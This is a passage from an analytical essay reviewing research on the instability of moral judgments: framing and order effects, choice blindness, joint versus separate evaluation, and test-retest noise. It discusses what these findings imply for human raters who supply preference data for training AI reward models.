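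The evidence is also narrow, because most of it comes from one scenario and its close variants. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from close variants, which changed details such as the catastrophe or the number of lives. The average effect was about 0.54 in both groups. It was 0.46 across all scenarios other than the original, including the close variants, so the remaining 36 effects must have been weaker on average. A rough calculation puts their average at about 0.3, before any correction for missing studies.

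The disease problem may not measure moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, leaves it out of her survey of framing effects because it asks which program people favor, not which one is morally right. That is a fair reason not to treat it as a measure of moral belief. This objection matters less for comparison data, because raters also pick the better of two options and usually don't say whether either is morally right.

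### Order, and smaller changes of wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested the effects of wording and order on dilemmas that included the trolley cases. Whether they described identical outcomes as killing people or as saving them strongly influenced what people decided. Order changed the pattern of answers in a series of dilemmas of the same kind, but had no major effect in two other series.

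Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) re-examined these data in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* and found that order had affected judgments of some cases much more than others. On a scale from −5 to +5, people's agreement with turning the trolley averaged 2.9 when they judged that case first, but only 1.5 when they had already considered two cases of killing a healthy person to save five patients, one by taking his organs and the other by a fatal brain scan. Order hardly affected judgments of those two harsher cases.

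Wiegmann and colleagues then gave 50 people in Göttingen five cases in which one death would save three railroad workers. Half judged the cases in order from the switch case to the footbridge case, and the other half judged them in reverse. Of those who judged the switch case first, 32% disagreed with throwing the switch, compared with 68% of those who judged it last. The footbridge case's average rating was 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 6 in both orders. With only 25 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches earlier studies. Condemning one act makes people harsher on a later one, but approving of an act doesn't seem to make them more lenient.

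Order can matter in more ordinary cases too. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron that Demaree-Cotton describes, people read two versions of a story in which Nick is selling a car that may have a serious defect and lies about it to the buyer, Kathy. Kathy is a stranger in one version and Nick's friend in the other. When people read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. When they read the friend version first, 66% did. Professional philosophers are no less prone to order effects, according to *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

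Wiegmann and colleagues suggest one reason for the lopsided pattern, though they did not test it. People who condemn pushing the man may look for a justification, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then apply it to every case that follows. If so, order effects would not clearly show that people lack principles, because the first case would determine which principle came to mind and people would then apply it fairly consistently.

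Smaller changes of wording often have little effect. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had 740 people in the United States judge 15 acts, from diverting a trolley to drunk driving. Some people rated how far they agreed that each act was "wrong", and others that it was "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Half saw the word "morally" before the adjective. On a 9-point scale, average disapproval ranged only from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Where the wording made a difference, it changed how strongly people disapproved but didn't turn disapproval into approval.

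The order of the cases had a larger effect in the same study. Average disapproval across three trolley cases was 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last. Adding "morally" to the question made a clear difference only for someone who ate strange food sloppily, whom people condemned less when the word was included (3.37 against 4.09). That seems reasonable, since bad table manners needn't be immoral, and it suggests people read the question with some care.

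These results count against an extreme version of the view, in which any change to the question might change the answer. Answers seem to change most when the question gives people a different starting point or a different case for comparison.

### Resemblance to earlier examples

A set of experiments on imaginary animals suggests that cues sometimes keep their influence even when people have a clear rule. The task was not a moral one, but it has an advantage over moral dilemmas because everyone agrees on the right answer.

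*Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes the original study by Allen and Brooks (1991), in which people learned that an animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a "digger" otherwise. They practiced on eight animals and then sorted eight new ones, each of which matched a practice animal except that it had gained or lost its spots. For example, a practice animal with six legs, a round body and spots is a builder, but the same animal without spots is a digger because it has only one of the three features. People were slower or less accurate with a new animal when the matching practice animal belonged to the other category than when it belonged to the same one.

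Between them, Allen and Brooks and later researchers had already pointed out two flaws in the design, both of which made the misleading animals harder to sort by the rule itself. Someone who checked the features in the order given could sort the other new animals after two features but always needed the third for the misleading ones. Animals that fit their category on all three features, which are the easiest to sort, were never among the misleading ones. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both flaws, the effect disappeared. It came back when they made the new animals look more like the practice animals.

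A later series of experiments avoided the problem by varying only features that the rule didn't mention. In *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) gave people a rule that always gave the right answer, along with some examples of it, and found that resemblance to the examples still affected both speed and errors. They concluded that people can't suppress this influence. Brumby and Hahn (2017) point out in *Ignore Similarity If You Can* that it persisted even when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. However, people made errors on only 5% to 9% of the items, so the rule decided nearly all of the answers. If the finding carries over to moral judgment, written guidelines would reduce a rater's reliance on surface cues but not eliminate it.

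### Defending an answer one did not give

People may also construct the reasons for a judgment after making it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey that asked how far they agreed with various moral statements. A conjuring trick then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, so someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have rejected it. The researchers asked participants to explain their answers. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

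This phenomenon is known as choice blindness, and it makes asking raters for their reasons a less reliable way to learn their principles. It is weaker evidence about the original judgments, because someone might hold a settled opinion, trust the sheet of paper more than their memory of filling it in, and then feel obliged to defend what it shows. But a person who firmly held a principle should find it odd to argue against it, and many people apparently did not.

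### Cues that failed to replicate

In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as Slovic's paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people may build preferences "using whatever cues are available". For a while, psychologists seemed to be finding that almost any cue, including a bad smell in the room, could influence moral judgments.

The best-known example was the claim that people who feel disgusted for an unrelated reason condemn moral wrongs more severely. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of 0.11, enough to move an even split to about 54%. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was −0.01, essentially zero. The effect had looked strongest when the disgust came from a taste or smell, so a large replication of a taste experiment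 was a good test. In *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) reported 11 studies in which a total of 1,137 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral and then judged moral violations. The bitter drink had no reliable effect on their judgments.

In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that psychologists were wrong to treat priming and framing effects as signs of the same instability. Framing effects have held up well, but social psychology's findings on priming, in which an incidental feature of the surroundings is supposed to shift a person's whole way of thinking, have not. Holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk, for example, doesn't transform anyone's moral judgments.

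The contrast is not absolute, because framing effects also shrink after correction for publication bias. But they only shrink to 0.22, and the disease problem has replicated many times. The cues that reliably sway people are in the question they are answering or in the questions just before it. This suggests that raters' physical surroundings are less of a concern than the text of the answers they compare.

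Knobe also explains framing effects differently, by proposing that people have several stable intuitions that contradict one another. A question about lives saved brings out the intuition that the sure program is right, and a question about deaths brings out the intuition that the gamble is right. Knobe reports having both at once, much as a visual illusion persists after one knows that it is an illusion. On this account, the wording of a question determines which existing intuition people consult, rather than leading them to invent a new preference.

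Average responses from two separate groups can't settle whether Slovic or Knobe is right, since both would expect the majority to change sides in the disease problem. The result is also much the same for a developer who pools those responses, because a wording effect that everyone shares won't average out, and a reward model could learn it as reliably as anything else. The two accounts differ more in what they imply for a person who sees both versions. Knobe notes a third intuition, that the right answer can't differ between the two versions. Someone with that intuition already has a reason to reconsider at least one of their intuitions about the individual versions.

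## The view that people become more consistent when they compare and reconsider

Most experiments on moral judgment record only a person's first answer. In ordinary life people can change their minds, and often someone gives them a reason to. A parent who scolds one child for something the other got away with will probably hear a complaint, and may then scold both children or neither.

The third view of moral judgment gives more weight to people's corrections than to their first answers. First answers are unreliable because wording and order affect them. But people want to treat similar cases alike, and they revise a judgment when they notice that it conflicts with another one. If that is right, judgments that people have had a chance to compare reflect their principles better than first answers do.

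### Treating like cases alike

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar illustrate the idea with a wartime story. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed near death at a family's door. The mother admired him but knew the Nazis would murder her family if they found him there, so she reluctantly concluded that the family should hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one in danger. She was repelled by the thought of that family surrendering Marius, and she changed her mind about Jan because she could see no morally relevant difference between the two.

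Campbell and Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone has quick reactions to two cases, and the reactions pull in opposite directions.
2. The person notices that the cases are alike and looks for a morally relevant difference.
3. If no difference seems relevant, the conflict feels uncomfortable, which gives the person a motive to resolve it.
4. The person either revises the less secure reaction or proposes a new difference, which a further case can test.

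The philosopher Peter Singer's argument about famine shows how the last step can repeat. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit. Many of them also think it is fine to spend money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child far away. Someone might defend the difference by saying that nobody else can save the drowning child, whereas many people could feed the starving one. Singer tests this defense by adding bystanders who do nothing. He argues that the duty to save the child remains, so the defender must find a better difference or change their mind about luxuries.

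The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents Campbell and Kumar's account as an optimistic response to the finding that people handle moral questions in two ways, one fast and emotional and the other slower and more deliberate. The two can clash, but comparing cases may be a good way to deal with that.

People can reason like this without stating a principle, as Marius's mother did. John Rawls's better-known method, reflective equilibrium, does use stated principles. As Fanselow describes it in a philosophy dissertation, a person works back and forth between intuitions, the principles that systematize them and other background beliefs, revising each until they all fit together. Fanselow objects that when an intuition conflicts with a principle, the method requires revising one of them but doesn't determine which. Comparing cases leaves the same choice open, since Marius's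 mother could have been just as consistent by deciding that the family in Oslo should surrender her son.

### What people do with a second chance

If people care about consistency, they should become more consistent when they get to answer again. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 1,313 people, after two smaller exploratory studies. People rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, so a consistent person would rate them the same. Everyone then rated the cases a second time. One group saw them on separate screens again. Another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third also saw both on one screen, but first looked at their own earlier ratings and said whether those were consistent.

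In the first round, people gave different ratings to 62% of the pairs, counting even a one-step difference on the scale. The inconsistency score also reflects the size of the differences, because it adds up the gaps between the two ratings across all five pairs. It runs from 0 to 25. The first-round average was 5.16, or about 1.7 steps for each pair that people rated differently, out of a possible five.

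| | Separate screens again | Side by side | Side by side, after a consistency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction in score | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| **What people did with pairs they had rated differently** | | | |
| Made the ratings equal | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Narrowed or closed the gap | 56% | 68% | 66% |
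| Left the gap as it was | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Widened the gap | 7% | 7% | 5% |

Seeing the cases side by side clearly helped. The difference of 15 percentage points between the first two groups is statistically reliable, though modest at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The prompt's extra ten points could easily be chance (p = 0.069), and people who got it were no more likely to fix an inconsistent pair than people who only saw the cases together. The ten points also depend on the averaging method. The percentages appear to be averages of each person's own reduction. If they are calculated from the group scores instead, the reductions are 28%, 42% and 46%, and the prompt adds only four points.

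Retest noise can't explain the improvement. It does make the lower half of the table look better than it should, because two ratings that differed because of a careless answer will often match the next time. But carelessness would also separate ratings that had matched, and the overall score, which includes those pairs too, fell in every group.

A more worrying possibility is that people became more consistent because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Two similar stories on one screen are a fairly strong hint. But asking people outright whether their answers are consistent is a much stronger one, and it added little or no consistency. This makes it less likely that people were just trying to please the researchers.

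People who openly acknowledged an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it. But some people resolved inconsistencies without acknowledging them, and others acknowledged an inconsistency and left it alone. Campbell and Kumar could reply that people respond to a conflict they feel but may not report. They would have more trouble explaining why anyone would admit to a conflict and then keep it, unless the person was fairly sure of both answers or didn't care enough to change one. At least a third of all the pairs were still inconsistent at the end.

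In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to recognize inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own. This held in two experiments, with samples of 814 and 1,623 people representative of the UK population. Making people account for their judgments, which should have curbed self-serving reasoning, had no effect. People spent longer reviewing others' answers, but this explained only a fraction of the gap. Luptakova and colleagues think the result fits the idea that consistency reasoning works best between people, as it did when Marius questioned his mother. A developer might therefore get more from having raters check one another's judgments instead of their own.

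### When comparison changes the principle

Seeing two cases together seems to help people correct mistakes, but it may also lead them to judge by a different standard.

Research on joint evaluation, in which people judge options side by side, has found many such shifts. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe an example in which one job pays you $75,000 and pays similar candidates the same, and another pays you $85,000 but pays similar candidates $95,000. People who consider the offers one at a time tend to prefer the fair one, while people who see both tend to prefer the higher-paying one.

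One explanation is that some features are easy to judge alone and others need a comparison. It is obvious that colleagues with the same credentials earn $10,000 more than you, but less obvious whether $85,000 is a good salary. When the two salaries are shown together, it is easy to see that $85,000 is better than $75,000.

The shift is sometimes an improvement that almost everyone would endorse. In a hiring experiment that Barak-Corren and Bazerman also discuss, employers who considered candidates separately preferred men for math tasks and women for verbal tasks. Employers who compared candidates side by side chose based on performance.

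The trolley cases are harder to interpret. Barak-Corren and Bazerman used two. In the "divert" case, a switch sends a boxcar away from three workers and onto a track where it kills one. In the "drop" case, a switch drops a large man in front of a boxcar so that his body saves five. Neither case involves touching anyone. Some people read only one case and decided whether to use the switch. Others read that both emergencies were happening at once and that they had time to use one switch or neither.

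This arrangement links each choice to a different principle. Dropping the man leads to the fewest deaths. Diverting the boxcar saves some lives without using anyone's death as a means. Doing nothing avoids causing any death.

| | Would drop, case judged alone | Would divert, case judged alone | Side by side: drop | Side by side: divert | Side by side: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "What would you do?" | 41% | 75% | 45% | 18% | 37% |
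| Second experiment, "What would you do?" | 41% | 88% | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Second experiment, "What should you do?" | 38% | 73% | 46% | 19% | 36% |

Diverting went from the more acceptable action to the least popular choice. The fall from 75% to 18% exaggerates the change, though, because people who would accept either action had to pick one. A fairer comparison uses the people who would accept diverting but not dropping, since one would expect them all to divert. If the groups were alike, these people made up at least 34% of the first experiment (75% minus 41%), but only 18% of people diverted. The same calculation gives at least 46% and 35% for the other two rows, so in all three rows about half as many people diverted as the separate judgments would suggest.

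Barak-Corren and Bazerman argue that comparison makes people look for a principle they can put into words. People dropped the principle that separates the two cases, which is harder to state than "save the most lives" or "don't kill anyone."

In the second experiment, people who had refused to act were asked to choose again, this time without the option of doing nothing. Of 62 such people, 37 chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. Most therefore preferred to save more lives, although someone who refuses to act because causing harm is wrong might be expected to prefer the unintended harm. In a third experiment, people who read only one case rated diverting as more moral than dropping, by 6.04 to 5.00 on a ten-point scale. People who compared the two cases favored dropping, though by less than half a point on a scale from −5 to 5.

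People may have switched their answers without changing their principles. When both emergencies happen at once, diverting the boxcar also means leaving five people to die whom you could have saved. That isn't true when the divert case stands alone. A person could give the intention principle the same weight throughout and still decide that two extra lives outweigh it. The results show that many people don't treat the principle as decisive, but not that everyone who switched had given it up.

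It is also unclear whether the joint condition led more people to follow the rule "don't kill anyone." More people did nothing in the joint condition (37%) than when they had only the divert case (25%), but fewer than when they had only the drop case (59%). Barak-Corren and Bazerman acknowledge that some may have done nothing simply because the choice was unpleasant.

Even so, the experiments complicate the third view. The people who compared the cases split mainly into those who would kill to save more lives and those who would not kill at all. The group became more divided, even if each person became more consistent. If the distinction between using someone's death and foreseeing it matters morally, people who discard that distinction because they can't explain it have become worse judges.

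Reflection doesn't always lead people to favor saving the most lives. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which people either thought about reasons or relied on intuition. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to costs and benefits in only one.

### Rankings that depend on the question

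The same doubt arises when the choice doesn't involve two emergencies at once. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 people. The studies compared a violent act, killing one person directly to save many others, with a less gruesome one, killing one person through an intervening mechanism to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse than the other act when they saw the two separately, but better when they saw them together.

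The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because comparison removed a clear preference for the indirect killing but hardly created the opposite preference. A conference poster on this research, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), gives the average ratings from one of the experiments, in which the direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect killing saved five. Judged separately, the direct killing scored 0.13 for moral rightness and the indirect killing scored 1.32. Judged together, the direct killing scored 0.59 and the indirect killing 0.50, nearly a tie.

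Changing the type of question had a larger effect. Landy and colleagues used three:

- **Choice:** Which of the two acts is more right?
- **Rating:** How right is each act, on a scale?
- **Matching:** How many people would the direct killing have to save to be exactly as right as the indirect killing that saves five?

Answering "20" to the matching question implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is the better act. Matching answers favored the direct killing for 92% of the pairs, but people who chose between the acts picked it for only 60%. In a separate experiment, the figures were 93% for matching and 53% for rating. Presumably, filling in a number makes people think about the trade-off between numbers, as it did in Slovic's road-safety problem, while horror at the act itself has more influence when they choose or rate.

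These comparisons come from different groups, but the pattern also appears within individuals. When 134 students answered both kinds of question about two weeks apart, they favored the direct killing for 86% of the pairs in matching and 53% in choice or rating. Random changes of mind wouldn't produce such a lopsided result. Students who said they trusted their intuition reversed somewhat more often.

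The effect also appears without gruesome stories. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people which of two cancer treatment programs was more ethical to fund. One saved more patients, and the other spared them a painful symptom. People favored the program that saved more patients in 85% of their matching answers but only 60% of their choices and ratings. They also gave survival more weight when they saw the programs side by side than when they saw them one after another.

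Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment, which is hard to deny for these cases. Supporters of the third view then have to explain why side-by-side judgments deserve more trust than separate ones when the two differ. One possible reason is that a person who has seen both options knows more. That works well for hiring, where the extra knowledge concerns performance. It works less well for the killings, because the people who judged separately already knew how many lives were at stake. Comparison made the number more noticeable, but whether people had been giving it too little weight is itself a moral question.

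Choice and rating gave nearly the same results, both for the killings and for the cancer treatments. A developer who asked raters for scores instead of choices, or the reverse, might therefore not change this bias much.

### Whether expertise helps

Moral philosophers compare cases for a living, so if practice in comparing cases were enough to make people consistent, they should be much harder to sway than other people.

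Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman have tested this view twice. In 2012 they found that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's, across trolley problems, cases of harm by action or omission, and cases in which luck decides how badly something turns out. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. To give expertise the best chance of helping, they used famous cases that the philosophers were likely to recognize.

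It made no detectable difference. In a version of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the question described deaths, and 32% chose it when the question described lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already held a stable opinion on them, were no more resistant.

As in the Göttingen experiment, order affected the switch case most. 24% of people gave it the same rating as pushing a man off a bridge when it came first, and 45% did when it came second. If this effect comes partly from wanting to be consistent, it is a problem for the third view, because people who try to treat like cases alike can reach different judgments depending on which case they judged first.

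Half of the participants were told to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others over the trolley cases, but order and framing affected them just as much. Reflection made them less likely to rate the two trolley cases alike (39% against 54%), so in this study more thought led people to draw more distinctions. Comparison had the opposite effect in the experiments by Barak-Corren and Bazerman, so thinking hard about one case at a time seems to be quite different from comparing two cases directly.

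The principles that philosophers endorse may be unstable too, though the evidence is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this effect in the later study.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann reported more mixed results. The ethicists they tested showed some well-known biases but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Hiring philosophers as raters might therefore help a little, but it wouldn't remove the influence of wording and order.

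### Two answers are not two cases

The people in *Fallible but improvable* became more consistent by looking at two moral cases together. Raters usually see two answers to the same case side by side, so they do not get the benefit of comparing cases.

Suppose one user has promised to help a friend move house, another has promised to cover a colleague's shift, and both ask whether it is all right to stay at home. A rater who compares two answers to the first user may prefer the one that recommends keeping the promise. An hour later, the same rater may compare two answers to the second user and prefer the one that recommends staying at home to rest. The conflict isn't visible on either screen, so the rater would have to remember the earlier choice and notice that the cases are alike. That is impossible if a different rater judged the earlier case.

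Seeing two answers together can also help raters notice errors. In the PRISM example, the answers name different South African presidents, so the rater knows that at least one is wrong and can check. But joint evaluation gives extra weight to whatever is easier to judge by comparison, which may not be the morally important feature. For example, raters can easily tell which of two answers is longer, even when they would struggle to say whether either one is too long.

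A developer who wanted the kind of comparison Campbell and Kumar describe would have to show raters two prompts that raise the same moral question, along with the answers they preferred, and let them change their minds. Someone would first have to decide which prompts are morally alike, and raters might reasonably disagree with that decision. Raters might also settle on whichever principle is easiest to put into words.

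## How many people switch when a case is reworded, and whether switching is an error

The three views of moral judgment make different predictions about framing effects. If people mostly follow principles, few should change their answer when only the wording changes. If they build their answers from the question, many should change it. If they care about consistency, those who switch should regard it as a mistake once they notice. To compare these predictions, we need to know how many people switch and whether the two versions of a case are alike enough for switching to be a mistake.

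### From group percentages to individuals

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure program when they read about lives saved, and 22% of a different group chose it when they read about deaths. The 50-point gap may look like the share of people who switch, but nobody in the experiment had the chance to switch. Suppose that the two groups were alike, and that everyone could have answered both versions without remembering the first. The same percentages would fit either of these populations, and many in between:

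| | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sure program in both versions | 22% | 0% |
| Gamble in both versions | 28% | 6% |
| Sure program for lives saved, gamble for deaths | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble for lives saved, sure program for deaths | 0% | 22% |
| **Total who switch** | **50%** | **94%** |

To derive these limits, let *a* be the share of people who choose the sure program both times, *c* the share who go along with the wording (the sure program for lives saved, the gamble for deaths), and *d* the share who do the reverse. Then

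a + c = 72% and a + d = 22%, so c − d = 50%

and the share who switch is

c + d = 50% + 2d

Since *d* can't be less than zero, at least 50% of people switch. Everyone in *d* chooses the sure program in the deaths version, and only 22% of people do that, so *d* is at most 22% and at most 94% of people switch. For any two percentages *p* and *q*, the minimum is the difference between them, and the maximum is the smaller of *p* + *q* and 200% − *p* − *q*.

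The top of the range is far-fetched, because it requires 22% of people to react to the wording in the opposite way to everyone else. But a figure well above 50% is plausible, because 62% would switch if people's answers to one version were unrelated to their answers to the other.

Demaree-Cotton treats the bottom of this range as the answer. She is responding to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. She replies that this depends on how often the frame, meaning the wording or the order, determines what someone believes. She counts a frame as determining a belief if changing only the frame would have led the person to form a belief inconsistent with it.

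She estimates how often that happens by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In the story of Nick's lie about the car, 88% of people in one order and 66% in the other thought it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger, so she estimates a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's answer. Across 30 statistically significant effects, she finds that an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same if the framing had changed (range 60% to 96%). Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of being wrong, so she concludes that he hasn't made his case. She also expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable, because framing effects outside ethics tend to weaken when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake.

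McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the subtraction hides differences between people and doesn't give the probability that a frame decided a randomly chosen person's judgment. By the limits above, between 22% and 46% of people could have answered differently about Nick's lie. Demaree-Cotton's best result, the 96%, comes from cases in which two acts differ only in how they turned out, by luck. 62% of people judged the acts morally equal in one order and 66% did in the other, so anywhere from 4% to 72% could have changed their answer.

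So her 80% is the most that could stay the same when the framing changes, but the objection doesn't show that the true figure is much lower. It will be close to 80% if a frame nearly always pushes people in the same direction. That is plausible for "saved" and "die", but less so for the order of cases, since an earlier case might make some people harsher and others more lenient.

Her figure also doesn't show who switches, as she acknowledges. Everyone might be swayed a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people might always be swayed and the rest never. A developer could look for the susceptible raters only if the second is true.

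Giving the same people both versions is the direct way to find out, but researchers seldom do it. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues pooled used within-person designs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing groups can't accurately estimate how far framing affects moral judgment, and they tested four types of framing effect on the same people. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton set out to rebut a broader claim about moral intuitions in general.

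### How often answers change when the question does not

Even when the same people answer both versions, some of the switches will be retest noise.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured this noise for dilemmas like the trolley cases. They asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six situations, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". About a week later, the same people judged the same dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The ratings that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small shift around the middle of the scale. The crossings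 were also spread across many people, with 54% of the participants crossing the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

Some of these people might have changed their minds for a good reason. To check, the researchers brought 241 of them back for a third round. About 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings. People who scored higher on an open-mindedness questionnaire were no more likely to change.

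The researchers also argue that changes made for a reason should last, and that these generally didn't. The evidence for this is less clear. People who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again a week later. But only 12% of ratings crossed in that second interval, so by a rough calculation about a third of these people went back, and many of the new answers may have lasted.

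In a trolley dilemma, people decide whether to act or do nothing, whereas raters choose between two options. Deciding which of two patients should get a kidney is closer to the rater's task. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had people make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the details to make the repeats harder to recognize.

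On the three easy repeated comparisons, where nearly everyone favored the same patient, people made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three that divided people, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for the others. They also departed from their usual choice more often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, which the researchers estimated from all of each person's choices.

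Percentages of this kind understate how often two answers disagree. Someone who picks Patient A in eight of ten sessions makes their usual choice 80% of the time, but if you draw two of the ten answers at random, they will differ in 16 of the 45 pairs, or 36%. By the same reasoning, the spread of scores in this study implies that two answers to one of the divisive comparisons would differ roughly a fifth of the time. This is the rate to compare with the results of a within-person framing experiment, which usually has just one answer from each person to each wording.

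### A change of mind or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with more people. The analysis covered 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions. Participants chose between patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. When a comparison was repeated, they departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

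The researchers separate two kinds of change in a person's choices. A legitimate change comes from reflection or experience, and an AI system trained on those choices should follow it. A change caused by tiredness, a lapse of attention or the time of day is noise, and the system should ignore it. The distinction is clear enough in principle but hard to apply to real choices.

Some people based their decisions on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, or they may have been working out what mattered to them. Their early answers are the better guide to what they value if they were tired, and their later answers are better if they were still working it out. The recorded choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons too. That should help, although people can sincerely give reasons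 for an answer they never gave, which is known as choice blindness.

Both kidney studies also fitted statistical models to people's choices, which shows how instability affects a system that learns from those choices. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. When the researchers simulated someone who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models of different sessions still agreed on only 89% of comparisons. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from the modeling rather than from changes in that person's judgment.

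Keswani and colleagues compared how well models predicted different people's choices. They called a person stable if the person's repeated answers mostly matched and the models fitted to each session agreed. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the small networks for every group.

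Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice a fifth of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual choice will be wrong a fifth of the time. But for the least stable people, errors also tended to increase with the number of choices made since training, in three of the four starting sessions. Pure noise would not make errors more frequent over time, so some of these people had probably changed how they weighed the features, for better or worse.

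### What a framing study has to show

Because retest noise is this common, a within-person study needs a comparison group that answers the *same* version twice, after the same interval. Suppose 30% of people change their answer when a dilemma is reworded. The wording clearly matters if only 5% of the comparison group change theirs, but it explains much less of the switching if 25% do.

When a study has no such group, we can learn from the direction of the switches, as with Slovic's preference reversals and the students in Landy and colleagues' study.

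Group percentages remain useful because random changes in both directions cancel out and can't produce the 50-point gap in the disease problem.

Most framing effects are much smaller than that one. After correction for publication bias, McDonald and colleagues' pooled estimate would shift an even split by about nine percentage points. A larger share of people crossed the midpoint in the week between Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first two rounds, with no change of wording. A real nine-point effect can therefore account for only a minority of the switches that a within-person study would find. The evidence is consistent with the view that people give steady answers to easy questions and unsteady answers to close ones, and that wording tips some of the close ones in a predictable direction. It doesn't support the view that a typical person's moral answers depend on phrasing.

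### Whether the two versions describe the same case

Switching is an error only if both versions have the same right answer. Critics of the disease problem doubt that they do, for two main reasons.

David Mandel's objection is that people can hear a number as a minimum. "200 people will be saved" is still true if 250 are saved, and the sentence leaves out what happens to the other 400. Now take a reader who simply wants as many people as possible to live:

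- **Lives saved:** the sure program saves at least 200. The gamble saves 200 on average, so the sure program looks better.
- **Deaths:** the sure program kills at least 400. The gamble kills 400 on average, so the gamble looks better.

This reader switches just as the majority did, without being inconsistent.

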